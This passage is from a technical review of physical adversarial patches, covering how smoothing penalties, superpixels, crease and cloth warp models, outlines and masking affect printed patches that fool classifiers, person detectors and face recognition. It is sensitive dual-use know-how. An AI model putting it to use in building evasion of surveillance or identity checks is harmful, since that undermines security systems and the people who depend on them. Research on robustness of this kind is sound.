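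Classifiers show the same asymmetry. In digital tests on ResNet50, Fendley and colleagues found that patches computed at large sizes were more likely to work when shrunk than patches computed at small sizes were to work when enlarged. They suggest that a patch with more pixels depends less on any one of them, and so develops patterns that survive at lower resolution. Their experiment covered 100 target labels, so it is much stronger evidence than the test of four T-shirts.

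Computing a patch for a range of sizes also helps it work when resized. Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, simulated patches at different distances from the camera and pasted them into ImageNet photographs. The photograph stayed the same while the patch shrank, so the test resembles printing the patch at the wrong size more than moving the camera away. They averaged the success rate on ResNet-50 over a 10-metre span of simulated distances, where the metre is an arbitrary unit. For the five easiest target labels, the average rose from 0.31 for patches computed at 7 metres to 0.67 for patches computed over 4 to 10 metres. For the five hardest, it rose from 0.04 to 0.20.

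Larger patches did better than smaller ones, even within the range of sizes used in the computation. Averaging over sizes makes a patch more tolerant of a printing error, but a patch printed too small still loses some effect.

### Penalising fine detail

An attacker can also discourage fine detail directly. Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between each pixel and its neighbours below and to the right:

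TV(p) = Σ √[ (p(i, j) − p(i+1, j))² + (p(i, j) − p(i, j+1))² ]

where p(i, j) is the value of the pixel in row i and column j. Like the non-printability score, it enters the attack's loss with a chosen weight.

Total variation (TV) mainly penalises repeated changes in pixel value, so it penalises fine patterns more than coarse ones. In a row of 100 pixels with stripes alternating between 0.9 and 0.1, stripes one pixel wide produce 99 changes of 0.8, for a total of 79.2, while stripes ten pixels wide produce nine changes, for a total of 7.2. A single sharp edge adds 0.8, and so does a gradual slope between the same two values, so TV favours neither sharp nor soft edges.

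Woo and Lee varied the weight from 0 to 40 for strips placed around a car, in digital tests on their YOLOv3 detector. They computed all the patches with simulated weather. The figures are the average drop in the detector's objectness score for each patch.

| TV weight | Ordinary images | Images with simulated weather |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.18% | 36.76% |
| 1 | 80.79% | 71.32% |
| 2.5 | 79.37% | 71.80% |
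| 4 | 76.23% | 69.17% |
| 5.5 | 72.54% | 66.72% |
| 20 | 53.52% | 56.26% |
| 40 | 47.19% | 53.23% |

Too much smoothing weakened the patch, which was almost a single colour at a weight of 40. The poor result without any smoothing penalty is more surprising, because a penalty normally limits what an attack can achieve. Woo and Lee say that a patch with too little smoothing lacks the regular structure needed for stable use in the physical world, but this test used no printed patches.

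Averaging may be the better explanation, since it also happens in digital tests. The strip was 400 pixels long, and the detector received the whole image at 256 × 256 pixels. Even a strip spanning the image would have had 1.6 patch pixels per image pixel, and a strip beside one car would have had more. Without the penalty, the computation could optimize detail that the resizing then removed.

The run at a weight of 0 may also have gone badly. Each weight appears to have had only one run, and the nearly plain strip at a weight of 40 beat the detailed one at 0. The nearly plain strip also did much better than random strips, which lowered objectness by 20.65% on ordinary images. The sweep leaves out mAP, which disagreed with objectness in Woo and Lee's test of weather training. The safest conclusion is that a moderate penalty did no harm on this detector and probably helped a great deal.

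The reasoning applies to any model that shrinks its input, including classifiers, but the best penalty weight will vary because it depends on the scale of the attack's loss and the number of pixels in the patch. Shrestha and colleagues also changed the penalty. They multiplied each difference by a factor that is close to zero wherever an ordinary reference design has a strong edge, so that the penalty removed noise from plain areas without erasing the design's outlines.

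### Building the patch from larger blocks

TV leaves the computation free to use gradual shading, and shading can also change when a patch is resized. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, built patches from superpixels instead, which are groups of neighbouring pixels that share one colour. Their method repeats five steps, starting from random noise:

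1. A clustering algorithm called SLIC puts each pixel into one of K groups. It chooses the group with the smallest distance √(ω·D_s² + D_c²), where D_s is the distance in position, D_c the difference in colour, and ω the weight given to position.
2. Every pixel takes the average colour of its group.
3. The program rotates and scales the patch at random, changes its brightness and contrast, adds noise, and pastes it onto photographs of people.
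4. YOLOv2 processes the photographs. The loss is its highest objectness score plus 2.5 times the patch's TV.
5. The program works out how each pixel should change to lower the loss, adjusts the pixels, and groups them again.

The fifth step is the difficult one because each pixel belongs to only one group, so a tiny change in its colour usually has no effect on the grouping but occasionally changes it suddenly. Bagley and colleagues hold the groups fixed while they calculate the gradient. Changing one pixel in a group of n then shifts the group's shared colour by 1/n of that change, so every pixel gets the average gradient of its group. If four pixels have gradients of 0.4, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, each receives 0.2. They regroup the pixels in the next round, which allows the boundaries to move. Earlier superpixel attacks fixed the boundaries before the computation began.

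In the digital tests, a lower average precision (AP) means a stronger attack. The detector's own output without a patch served as the correct answer, so AP without a patch is 100.

| Patch | AP on YOLOv2 |
|---|---|
| Random pixels | 92.23 |
| Ordinary patch | 24.97 |
| Ordinary patch, computed without a printability penalty | 44.60 |
| Patch grouped into superpixels after the computation | 30.64 |
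| Superpixel patch, K = 4,000 | 22.23 |
| Superpixel patch, K = 3,600 | 16.28 |

The ordinary patch follows the method in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), which also includes random scaling, so the comparison tests whether superpixels provide any benefit beyond EOT.

Superpixels may add less than the table suggests. The two superpixel patches have almost the same settings but differ by 6 points, while the weaker one beats the ordinary patch by only 3. Their settings also come from a sweep over K, ω and the TV penalty, all with one random seed, so random variation between runs could account for much of the advantage. But neither superpixel patch used a printability penalty, and they beat the ordinary patch made without one by 22 to 28 points. Both also did better than the ordinary patch on six of seven other detectors, the exception being YOLOv5s.

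In the sweep, patches with fewer than about 1,000 superpixels were ineffective, and using more than that brought no further improvement. The total variation (TV) penalty made almost no difference, perhaps because grouping pixels into superpixels had already removed most of the fine detail it penalises.

These digital results are averages over the whole test set, so they don't show whether the advantage grows as a patch gets smaller, which is the method's main purpose. In a physical test that comes closer to showing this, Bagley and colleagues displayed the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures and filmed them from 2 to 9 metres away. The superpixel patches lowered YOLOv2's objectness score more than the ordinary patch at most distances. All the patches tended to weaken as the camera moved back, and the scores fluctuated so much that Bagley and colleagues call the performance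 erratic. The detector also became less sure of the cardboard figures at longer range when there was no patch, which makes it harder to measure how much effect the patches lost.

Bagley and colleagues did not test classifiers. Large blocks of colour should resist averaging with any model, but the number of blocks would probably have to change. A patch with 3,600 superpixels has roughly 60 along each side. If the patch fills 30% of the width of a 224-pixel image, each superpixel is about one image pixel wide. If the patch shrinks to half that width, about four superpixels blend into each image pixel. A small patch on a classifier would need fewer and larger blocks, possibly fewer than the 1,000 or so needed against YOLOv2.

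## What happens when a patch bends, wrinkles or stretches?

A patch printed at the right size can still change shape when someone attaches it to a mug, a forehead or a T-shirt. Yuan and Zhang list rotation, scaling, translation, perspective and brightness as the changes that EOT usually samples. Even in combination, these changes keep a flat patch's straight lines straight, but a bent or creased surface can curve them because it moves some parts of the pattern further than others.

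### How far one bend moves a pixel

A sticker on a face or a hat is never flat, so attacks on face recognition had to model bending early on. *AdvHat* (2019) describes a printed paper sticker worn on a hat to fool ArcFace, a model that identifies people by comparing photographs of faces. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), the method maps the sticker onto a parabolic cylinder, a sheet that curves in only one direction, and then tilts it up or down.

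Wei, Guo and Yu (2021), in *Adversarial Sticker*, use the same kind of curve for stickers on the face itself and fit it to a 3D model of the wearer. In cross-section, the surface is

z = a(x − c)² + b

where x is the position across the sticker and z the height. The highest point is at x = c and has height b, and a sets how sharply the surface falls away on either side. Paper bends but hardly stretches, so the distance along the curve must equal the sticker's flat width w:

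∫₀^wₙ √(1 + 4a²(x − c)²) dx = w

Solving this gives wₙ, the sticker's width as seen from the front.

Take a sticker 10 centimetres and 100 pixels wide, centred on a curve with a = −0.01. At its top, this surface is about as curved as a jar 10 centimetres across. Ignoring perspective, the pixels move as follows:

| Distance from the centre when flat | Distance when bent | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
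| 25 pixels | 24.1 pixels | 0.9 pixels |
| 50 pixels (the edge) | 44.6 pixels | 5.4 pixels |

The bend moves each edge six times as far as the point halfway between the centre and that edge. Shrinking a flat sticker to 89 pixels wide would put both edges in the right place, but the halfway points would be 1.8 pixels too close to the centre. The bend also narrows the pattern more near the edges, so a stripe four pixels wide keeps its width at the centre but looks about three pixels wide at the edge.

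### Bent stickers on faces

Wei and colleagues used ordinary decorative stickers instead of a computed pattern, and searched for a position and angle that would make a face recognition model name the wrong person. They ran the search once with the bending model and once as if the stickers would stay flat, then stuck them on nine people and filmed each person turning their head. Across three face recognition models, the stickers placed with the bending model succeeded in 82% to 98% of video frames, and those placed without it in 33% to 60%. The gap was between 36 and 50 percentage points in all 27 comparisons.

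Ignoring curvature therefore considerably weakened this attack. But the stickers bent on the face in both cases and differed only in position, so the gap doesn't show how much bending weakens a given patch.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021) simulated one fixed forehead sticker under 100 random combinations of bending, rotation, movement, scaling and lighting. Some combinations weakened it much more than others. Because these factors all varied at once, the test can't isolate the effect of bending.

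Zheng and colleagues used the differences to change how EOT averages over conditions. Ordinary EOT weights every condition equally, whereas they gave a condition with loss L the weight 1 − L/λ and raised λ during the computation. With λ at 0.5, an easy condition with a loss of 0.1 has a weight of 0.8, and a hard one with a loss of 0.4 has a weight of 0.2. With λ at 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.6. The pattern therefore adapts to easy conditions first, and the harder ones gain influence later.

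A direct test would attach one computed patch to surfaces of several measured curvatures and photograph each from the front. No one seems to have run this test on ordinary image classifiers yet.

### Random creases

*DAP* (2023) describes a patch for hiding people from object detectors, made to resemble a picture such as a dog and meant for printing on a T-shirt. Its computation adds random creases. For each crease, the program picks a point (x₀, y₀) and a vector, then moves every pixel by the vector multiplied by

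m(x, y) = 1 − sin²θ · [(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)²] / (width² + height²)

Here θ is the angle between the vector and the line from the chosen point to the pixel, and the width and height are those of the patch. The numerator is the square of the pixel's distance from the crease line, so pixels on the crease move by the full vector and pixels further away move less. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) gives the same formula.

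The formula produces a much gentler change than the word "crease" suggests. If the crease runs down the middle of a square patch, m is 0.875 at the two sides, so they move seven eighths as far as the crease, and most of the change is a shift of the whole patch. The pixels move parallel to the crease, which curves the lines that cross it but hides none of the pattern. Several creases in different directions distort the pattern in more complicated ways.

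*DAP* then compares finished patches with and without digital creases, a kind of comparison missing for classifiers. The other patch in the table is a "naturalistic" one from earlier work, made with an image generator and without allowing for creases.

| Patch | Detector | mAP, flat | mAP, creased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic | YOLOv3 | 34.93% | 77.37% |
| Naturalistic | YOLOv3-tiny | 10.02% | 69.20% |
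| *DAP* | YOLOv3 | 32.63% | 37.70% |
| *DAP* | YOLOv3-tiny | 6.54% | 15.44% |

The creases made the naturalistic patch much less effective, raising mAP by 42 and 59 points, but barely weakened the *DAP* patch. Versions of the *DAP* patch made to resemble a bicycle and a cat also lost only 2 to 8 points. Much of the difference is probably because the *DAP* patch was computed to allow for creases. However, the two patches also came from different methods, and the test used the same kind of crease as the *DAP* computation. A *DAP* patch computed without creases would have made a better comparison.

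With real creases, both patches' success rates fell by ten percentage points, whereas in the digital test one fell by 59 points and the other by 9. The researchers printed the patches on paper and tested them against YOLOv3-tiny using photographs of a person holding them, then crumpled and rotated the paper and took more photographs. The naturalistic patch's success rate fell from 30% to 20%, and the *DAP* patch's from 75% to 65%. (The accompanying text implies 65% and 55% for the *DAP* patch, which is the same loss.) All the rates are multiples of 5%, so each may come from as few as 20 photographs, in which case a ten-point loss would be a difference of two photographs.

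Designing a patch to tolerate creases also weakens it slightly. When the researchers added creases to the random changes used to compute naturalistic patches, the detector's final mAP rose by 1.1 to 1.8 points.

*Vision Transformers* applies the crease model to classifiers. The researchers computed patches against four models that decide whether an image shows a person, adding one random crease at each step. In digital tests, the models misclassified 40.04%, 65.17%, 66.40% and 99.97% of images of people. The patches were very large, at 30% to 60% of the image's size, and the tests varied only their size and position. There was no comparison with a patch computed without creases or an ordinary design of the same size, so these rates show only that a patch computed with creases can work on a classifier.

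### Warping a pattern like cloth

Cloth stretches and wrinkles in many places at once, so a single curve or a few random creases describe it poorly. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) instead measured the deformation by printing a checkerboard on a T-shirt, filming people moving in it, and using software to find the corners of the squares in each frame. The corners form an 8 × 16 grid, according to the paper's supplement. Matching the same corner in two frames shows how far that point on the cloth moved.

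A thin-plate spline fills in the movement between the corners. For a pixel at p = (φ, ψ), its displacement in one direction is

Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σᵢ cᵢ U(‖p̂ᵢ − p‖), with U(r) = r² log r

where p̂ᵢ is the position of the i-th corner, or control point. The first three terms describe changes that keep lines straight, such as shifting, scaling and rotation. The sum adds the bending, with one coefficient cᵢ for each control point. The program solves a set of linear equations for the coefficients that make every control point move as it did in the video, once for horizontal movement and once for vertical. With 128 corners, each direction has 131 unknowns. The result is a smooth warp, so it can't represent wrinkles much finer than a checkerboard square or a fold that hides part of the cloth.

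Xu and colleagues used these warps as random changes in EOT, then computed a second pattern without the warps for comparison. The table gives the share of video frames in which the attack hid the wearer.

| Detector | Test | Without the spline | With the spline |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Digital | 48% | 74% |
| YOLOv2 | Printed T-shirt | 37% | 57% |
| Faster R-CNN | Digital | 34% | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN | Printed T-shirt | 26% | 47% |

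The digital tests used 534 frames from ten videos, and the printed tests used 928 frames from 24 videos. Xu and colleagues also printed a T-shirt with a patch computed by the method from *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, which was designed for stiff cardboard. That patch worked against YOLOv2 in only 18% of frames.

This was the first strong evidence that planning for moving cloth makes a printed pattern more effective. But the spline did not reduce the share of success lost in printing. On both detectors, the printed T-shirt kept about 77% of its digital success rate with or without the spline. The loss may have been so similar because the digital frames already showed people moving in wrinkled cloth.

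The spline's benefit also depended on the wearer's pose. Against YOLOv2, it raised success from 27% to 53% when the wearer crouched and from 52% to 63% when they ran in place, but only from 26% to 32% when they sat. Xu and colleagues attribute the poor result for sitting to hidden parts of the pattern, which no warp can restore. All these comparisons are between different patterns, so they don't measure how much effectiveness a single pattern loses when the cloth wrinkles.

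### The patch's outline

Bending also changes a patch's outline, which is already imperfect from cutting. Most patches are circles or squares, but in *Shape Matters*, Chen, Li and colleagues compute the outline as well as the colours. They draw rays from a central point and join the ends, so lengthening or shortening a ray moves that part of the outline.

To decide whether a pixel belongs to the patch, they divide its distance from the centre by the distance to the outline in the same direction. This ratio, q, is below 1 inside the patch and above 1 outside. A sudden switch at 1 would give the computation no gradient to follow, so they use a steep but smooth one:

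M = [tanh(−100(q − 1)) + 1] / 2

The mask value M is 0.88 at q = 0.99, 0.5 on the outline and 0.12 at q = 1.01. Late in the computation, M is rounded to 0 or 1.

To test the outline alone, Chen and colleagues made the patches plain white and computed only their shape, separately for each of 1,000 ImageNet images. These are the digital results on the classifier ResNet-152:

| Plain white patch | Share of the image | Images misclassified |
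|---|---|---|
| Square | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Circle | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Computed shape | 2.4% | 23.6% |
| Computed shape with its notches filled in | 5.7% | 5.0% |

Filling in the notches more than doubled the patch's area but removed most of its effect. Someone who cut around the points of a jagged white sticker but not into the notches would produce the same filled-in shape, so careless cutting could greatly weaken this kind of patch.

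The exact outline probably matters less for a patch with a strong pattern. When Chen and colleagues also computed the patch's colours, patches covering about 0.5% of the image succeeded on 52.2% of images with a computed outline and 44.8% with a circular one. At about 3% coverage, the rates were 97.9% and 97.8%. They did not test badly cut versions of the coloured patches.

Chen and colleagues also printed patches and took 50 photographs of ten kinds of object. The classifier got 16% of the photographs wrong without a patch and 60% wrong with the computed shape and colours, seen from straight ahead. When the patch was seen from 30 degrees to either side, the error rate was 40% or 44%. They suggest that an oblique view weakens the patch by changing its shape. But they report results for conventional patches only from straight ahead, so those patches may weaken just as much at an angle. With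 a plain white print of the computed shape, the error rate was 30%, or seven more photographs than with no patch. There was no white circle for comparison, so some of those errors could come from having a white object in the scene.

### Wrinkles without an adversarial pattern

Deformation can cause errors even when there is no patch. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, digitally wrinkled 300 photographs from 30 categories and tested them on four versions of CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies an image by matching it to written labels. Their program adds up ripples of three sizes around random centres to make a height map z. It then takes the colour for each position (u, v) from a displaced point:

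û = u + γᵤ ∂z/∂u, v̂ = v + γᵥ ∂z/∂v

The displacement is proportional to the slope, so the sides of a wrinkle distort the image most. γᵤ and γᵥ set the strength of the displacement. For each image, a search tried up to 350 settings to find wrinkles that looked natural but caused the model to make errors.

| Model | Accuracy, unaltered | Random wrinkles | Searched wrinkles |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 52% | 43% |
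| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 68% | 58% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 75% | 66% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 53% | 42% |

The column for random wrinkles appears to show results for wrinkle settings picked at random, without a search. If so, the search lowered accuracy by only a further 9 to 11 points, and most of the loss came from wrinkles that no attacker had chosen. Images with the wrinkles found by the search also misled models that describe images or answer questions about them. LLaVA-1.5's share of correct answers, for example, fell from 68% to 45%.

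The wrinkles may not have caused the whole effect. The program also changed each pixel's brightness, cutting it by 20% to 60% at the lowest points of the height map. Hu and colleagues call this change mild, but they did not test the warp without it. They also warped the whole photograph, including the object, whereas a wrinkled sticker leaves most of the object unchanged.

The result still matters for testing patches, because a flat control can't show how many errors the creases alone cause. The control for a creased patch needs to be an ordinary design of the same size and outline, printed on the same material and creased the same way. If the object wrinkles too, as a shirt or poster does, the test also needs photographs of the wrinkled object with nothing on it. The number of errors that creases add will vary. In the *DAP* test with crumpled paper, for example, the detector found the person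 every time when there was no adversarial patch.

Suppose a flat patch fools a classifier in 80% of photographs and a flat ordinary design fools it in 5%. After both are creased, the rates are 60% and 15%. The patch's success rate has fallen by 20 points, but the difference between the two rates, which is the part due to the patch's pattern, has fallen by 30 points, from 75 to 45.

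## What happens when part of a patch is covered, cut off or worn away?

Deep folds, tape, mud and careless cuts all keep the camera from seeing part of a patch. The patch should weaken gradually as more of it disappears if its effect is spread evenly over its surface, but it should fail abruptly if its effect depends on a few regions and one of them is lost.

### What each possibility predicts

Suppose every part of the patch adds the same amount to the target label's score, and the patch works on an image as long as a certain share of it stays visible. If the required share varies evenly from 30% to 70% across images, the success rate stays at 100% until 30% of the patch is lost, then falls steadily and reaches zero when 70% is lost.

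Let h be the share of the patch that is hidden. If the patch works only when k small regions are all visible, and damage hides each region independently with probability h, the success rate is (1 − h)^k. This rate falls fastest when h is near zero.

| Share hidden | Spread evenly | Needs 3 regions | Needs 10 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 73% | 35% |
| 30% | 100% | 34% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |

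If a patch's success rate drops sharply when a small part is covered, its effect may depend on a few regions, or it may be spread evenly across a patch that is barely strong enough and needs 90% of its area to work. Covering the same share in different places would distinguish the two explanations, because location should matter much more if the effect depends on a few regions. The main published tests cover random parts and average the results, so they can't show which explanation is right.

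### Hidden pixels on image classifiers

The most informative tests on classifiers come from research on a defence. *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) describes a method that finds the region that most influences the classifier's answer and draws a box around it, covering about 20% of the image. The method then hides randomly chosen pixels in the box, which an image-generating network can repaint afterwards.

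The digital tests of the defence used patches that filled 5% to 7% of the image. For ordinary patches without repainting, the detection rates imply the following shares of images that still received the target label, out of those in which the defence had found the patch.

| Images | 25% of pixels hidden | 50% of pixels hidden |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 16% | 0.1% |
| Ten ImageNet categories | 65% | 4% |
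| Faces | 3% | 0.1% |
| Scenes | 17% | 0.0% |

Hiding a quarter of the pixels removed most of the effect in three of the four cases, and hiding half removed nearly all of it. But scattered holes probably weaken a patch more than a missing corner of the same area, because they break up fine detail everywhere. Shao's blur test showed how much damage to fine detail can weaken a patch.

Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence. They computed new patches, each filling 7% of the image, with 50% or 75% of the patch's pixels hidden, then ran the whole defence, including the repainting. The attack's success rate was near 0% on all four datasets with 75% of the pixels hidden, and ranged from 28% to about 60% with 50% hidden.

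These figures reflect more than the effect of covering part of a patch. The near-zero result came from a failure to compute an effective patch, since success stayed close to 0% throughout the computation. Repainting also changes the outcome, because the network fills the hidden areas using the surrounding pixels, including what is left of the patch. With a quarter of the pixels hidden, ordinary patches on ImageNet still produced the target label in about 45% of images after repainting, compared with 16% without it.

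Half-hidden patches that still worked don't account for all of the 28% to 60% either. Hiding and repainting the whole box lowered the average success rate only from 48% to 22%. A fully hidden patch can't do anything, so the remaining 22% probably comes mostly from images where the defence missed the patch.

A printed patch seems to lose its effect more easily than a digital one when part of it is covered. Chen and colleagues printed Brown and colleagues' toaster patch, placed it beside a phone and filmed it, and it fooled the classifier in 80% of about 430 frames. With a quarter of the box hidden and repainted, the classifier still gave the target label in roughly 9% of the frames where the defence had found the patch, compared with 45% for the digital patches. Chen and colleagues suggest that the camera had already weakened the pattern. The comparison is rough, because the printed test used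 one object and a larger box. *Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal* (2023) tested ten patches physically, with a joystick and a sandal, and also found that a defence can reduce a patch's effect without hiding all of it.

### Covered posters and cutting errors

Tests on object detectors hide connected pieces of the patch, which is closer to what tape or mud does. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (*DePatch*, 2024) masked random parts of patches meant to hide people from YOLOv2. A patch made with the method from *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* lowered the detector's average precision (AP) to 32.87 when unmasked. With 10%, 20% and 30% of the patch masked, AP rose to 51.47, 60.16 and 74.72. A patch of random noise left AP at about 96 throughout.

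With the noise patch as the baseline, the masked patches kept 71%, 57% and 33% of the complete patch's effect. These figures are close to the 73%, 51% and 34% given by the formula for a patch that needs three regions, but AP isn't a success rate, and three points are a weak test of any formula. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the parts of a patch depend on each other, which they call "self-coupling", but a patch with little surplus strength could produce the same curve.

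They then printed the patches as posters and recorded 108 video frames for each condition. The ordinary poster hid its wearer in 2% of frames when 10% of it was covered, and in none when 30% was covered. It is uncertain how much the covering reduced the poster's effect, because the same poster's success rate when uncovered ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the distance.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, simulated careless cutting. Their patches are pieces of white insulating material with no printed pattern, and their shape has to hide a pedestrian from an ordinary camera and a heat camera at once. In digital tests on YOLOv3 with 120 images, the complete patches had a success rate of 73.33%. Removing 5% of the patch cost 5 percentage points, and removing 10% cost 12.5. (The paper prints a rate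 of 68.83% for the smaller cut, but a five-point drop gives 68.33%, or 82 of 120 images.)

Those losses are 6 and 15 of the 88 images on which the attack had succeeded, so removing 10% of the patch eliminated 17% of its successes. Patches made another way might lose less, because this search stops as soon as it finds a shape that succeeds, which leaves little margin for error. The attack also depends entirely on the patch's outline, as it did for the plain white patches in *Shape Matters*.

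### Hiding random parts during the computation

An attacker can prepare a patch for missing pieces by removing pieces while computing it. Cheng and colleagues repeat four steps:

1. Divide the patch into n × n blocks and erase each one with probability r.
2. Shift the pattern of erased blocks by a random distance, wrapping it around at the edges, so that the boundaries fall in a different place each time.
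3. Paste the patch onto photographs of people, leaving the erased blocks transparent.
4. Adjust the remaining pixels to lower the detector's score.

When a block is erased, the others have to lower the score without it. The program starts with large blocks (n = 2) and moves to smaller ones (n = 6), raising r from 0.2 to 0.5 for each block size. The full method also uses a new loss function. The table includes a version without this loss function, along with patches computed using three older ways of hiding parts of an image.

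| Hidden during the computation | AP, none masked | 10% masked | 20% masked | 30% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.87 | 51.47 | 60.16 | 74.72 |
| A regular grid | 37.88 | 51.81 | 66.18 | 78.28 |
| One random block (Cutout) | 39.31 | 47.41 | 53.55 | 61.07 |
| One region of more varied shape | 24.32 | 33.01 | 43.95 | 52.50 |
| Shifted blocks, old loss | 24.76 | 31.42 | 39.45 | 51.77 |
| Shifted blocks, new loss | 20.06 | 22.35 | 27.74 | 45.90 |

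Random hiding makes a finished patch more tolerant of masking on this detector. The full method's patch kept 97%, 90% and 65% of its effect as the masked share grew, which looks much more like the evenly spread curve. The new loss accounts for only part of the gain, since at 30% masking, shifted blocks with the old loss still gave an AP 23 points lower than hiding nothing.

The grid did not improve patches, but Cutout did help for a patch that is likely to be covered. It produced a weaker patch when nothing was masked but a clearly stronger one at 30% masking. This differs from the conclusion of Cheng and colleagues that the grid, Cutout and a third older method all fail to improve patches. Block size also mattered. Keeping n at 2 throughout worked better at 30% masking (44.11, against 47.75 for n = 6), while n = 6 worked better at 10% (26.40, against 32.31 for n = 2).

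Covering parts of a patch while it is being computed can also make it more effective when it is later used whole. *T-SEA* (2022) describes covering a random part of the patch with a mid-grey square, 40% as wide as the patch, in nine out of ten cases. This lowered mAP from 13.39 to 6.80 on YOLOv5, the detector used to compute the patch, and from an average of 48.25 to 32.54 on seven other detectors. The paper's explanation is that the patch can no longer rely too heavily on one area. A *T-SEA* patch still lost almost two thirds of its effect when Cheng and colleagues masked 30% of it.

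Designing a patch for one kind of missing piece may not help with another. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) deals with clothes, on which a camera may see the end of one copy of a pattern and the start of the next. Tiling an ordinary patch weakened the attack, raising the detector's AP from 0.352 to 0.827 (on a scale from 0 to 1). A texture computed from random crops of a repeating pattern kept its effect wherever the crop fell. Yet in the masking test by Cheng and colleagues, that kind of texture did worse than the ordinary patch, with an AP of 86.88 out of 100 at 30% masking.

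For classifiers, the best evidence comes from patches computed to survive the defence *Jujutsu*. With half the pixels hidden and repainted, these patches got past the defence in 28% to about 60% of images, compared with 2% to 13% for ordinary patches. But making the ImageNet patch more tolerant lowered its success rate without any defence from 99% to 76.8%. Cheng and colleagues saw no such loss on their detector, perhaps because they removed whole blocks instead of scattered pixels, and fewer pixels overall.

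### Damage that causes errors of its own

Destroying a patch doesn't always restore the correct label. When Chen and colleagues hid every pixel in the box without repainting, about 22% of the ImageNet images and about 40% of the face images received a label that was neither the target nor the correct one. The box was larger than the patch, so it also hid parts of the image that the patch hadn't covered.

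In *Robustness Out of the Box* (2020), Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues treat a patch as an especially difficult case of one object blocking the view of another. Standard classifiers also do poorly when ordinary objects block the view. In digital tests with single patches filling up to 10% of the image, one attack succeeded on 91.6% of images against a standard classifier and 7.8% against a classifier built to recognise and ignore whatever blocks the view. If both problems come from the same weakness, a standard classifier could still be wrong when mud or tape on a patch has stopped the pattern from working.

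Wear on the object itself can also fool a classifier, even without a patch. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* trains an image generator on photographs of clean and damaged traffic signs, then searches for realistic damage that makes a classifier fail, with up to 15 rounds of 30 attempts for each sign. Across eight classifiers, the average success rate was 91.41% on one set of signs and 93.32% on another. The damage also fooled a classifier in indoor and outdoor photographs of a printed 50 speed limit sign.

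Ordinary wear harms a classifier's accuracy much less than wear patterns found by searching for ones that cause errors. A classifier trained without simulated damage labelled 90.1% of real damaged signs correctly, and training it on simulated damage raised this to 95.4%. A classifier will therefore usually recognise a worn sign once its patch has failed. Colour loss from ageing makes this less certain because it affects both the patch and the sign.

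Covering a patch can appear to strengthen it. In the poster test by Cheng and colleagues, the *T-SEA* poster succeeded in 75% of frames when the wearer held one hand in front of it, but in no more than 46% at any distance when it was uncovered. The hand or the pose alone may have made the detector fail. Testing an ordinary poster behind the same hand would have shown how often that happens.

Subtracting such a control's failures is the usual correction, but it can understate the pattern's effect when the control fails often. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), a study of vision-language models that locate people, instead uses a conditional success rate:

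cASR = (1/|G|) · Σ fᵢ, summed over the images i in G

As with creases, a damaged adversarial patch needs a control, which here is a plain grey patch with the same damage. The conditional rate is the share of images the model gets wrong with the adversarial patch, counting only those it gets right with the grey one. Suppose the model fails on 60 of 100 images with the damaged grey patch, and on the same 60 and 20 more with the damaged adversarial patch. Subtracting the two failure rates gives 20 percentage points, while the conditional rate is 20/40, or 50%.

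## How precisely must a patch be placed?

How much misplacing a patch matters depends on the positions the attacker allowed for when computing it. The objective that Brown and colleagues used averages over a set of locations, L. The patch should work almost anywhere in the image if L covers all of it, but a single-point L produces a patch suited to one spot, such as a particular part of a face or road sign. An attacker can also choose a small area around the intended spot, so that the patch still works if it is a few pixels off.

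### Why a patch for one spot can be smaller

Each position where the patch might be placed is one more condition that its pattern has to satisfy. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels fits into a 224 × 224 image in 175 × 175 = 30,625 positions, but if it can slip by at most two pixels in each direction from its intended place, there are only 25. As with changes of view, more conditions generally require a stronger attack, which usually requires a larger patch.

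A patch designed for one position can also use the features around it. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, computed patches at fixed positions on faces. A patch near an eye came to look like a differently shaped eye, and one over an eyebrow like an eyebrow. Changing a feature that the face recognition model already relies on is probably easier than creating a new one, but the patch has to line up with the rest of the face.

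The researchers then kept each pattern fixed and tried it at every permitted position on the face. The patterns still worked only near their original positions, and the model's confidence in the wrong identity fell as the patch moved away.

*Generate (non-software) Bugs to Fool Classifiers* (2019) describes a similar trade-off on image classifiers. One of its two methods produces perturbations that still work when moved. The other, which also optimises the perturbation's location, succeeded more often but produced less robust perturbations.

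### Patches for any position

Most image classifiers in these tests are convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in the image. Moving a patch sideways therefore produces much the same response in a different place. Rotating the patch changes the response more, because a filter that responds to a vertical edge may not respond to the same edge once it is tilted.

This may be why Brown and colleagues could place their toaster patch at random positions but advised keeping the printed sticker within 20 degrees of upright. On a round sticker 10 centimetres across, a 20-degree turn moves points on the edge about 1.7 centimetres. They give no success rates for different angles, so 20 degrees is practical advice, not a measured limit.

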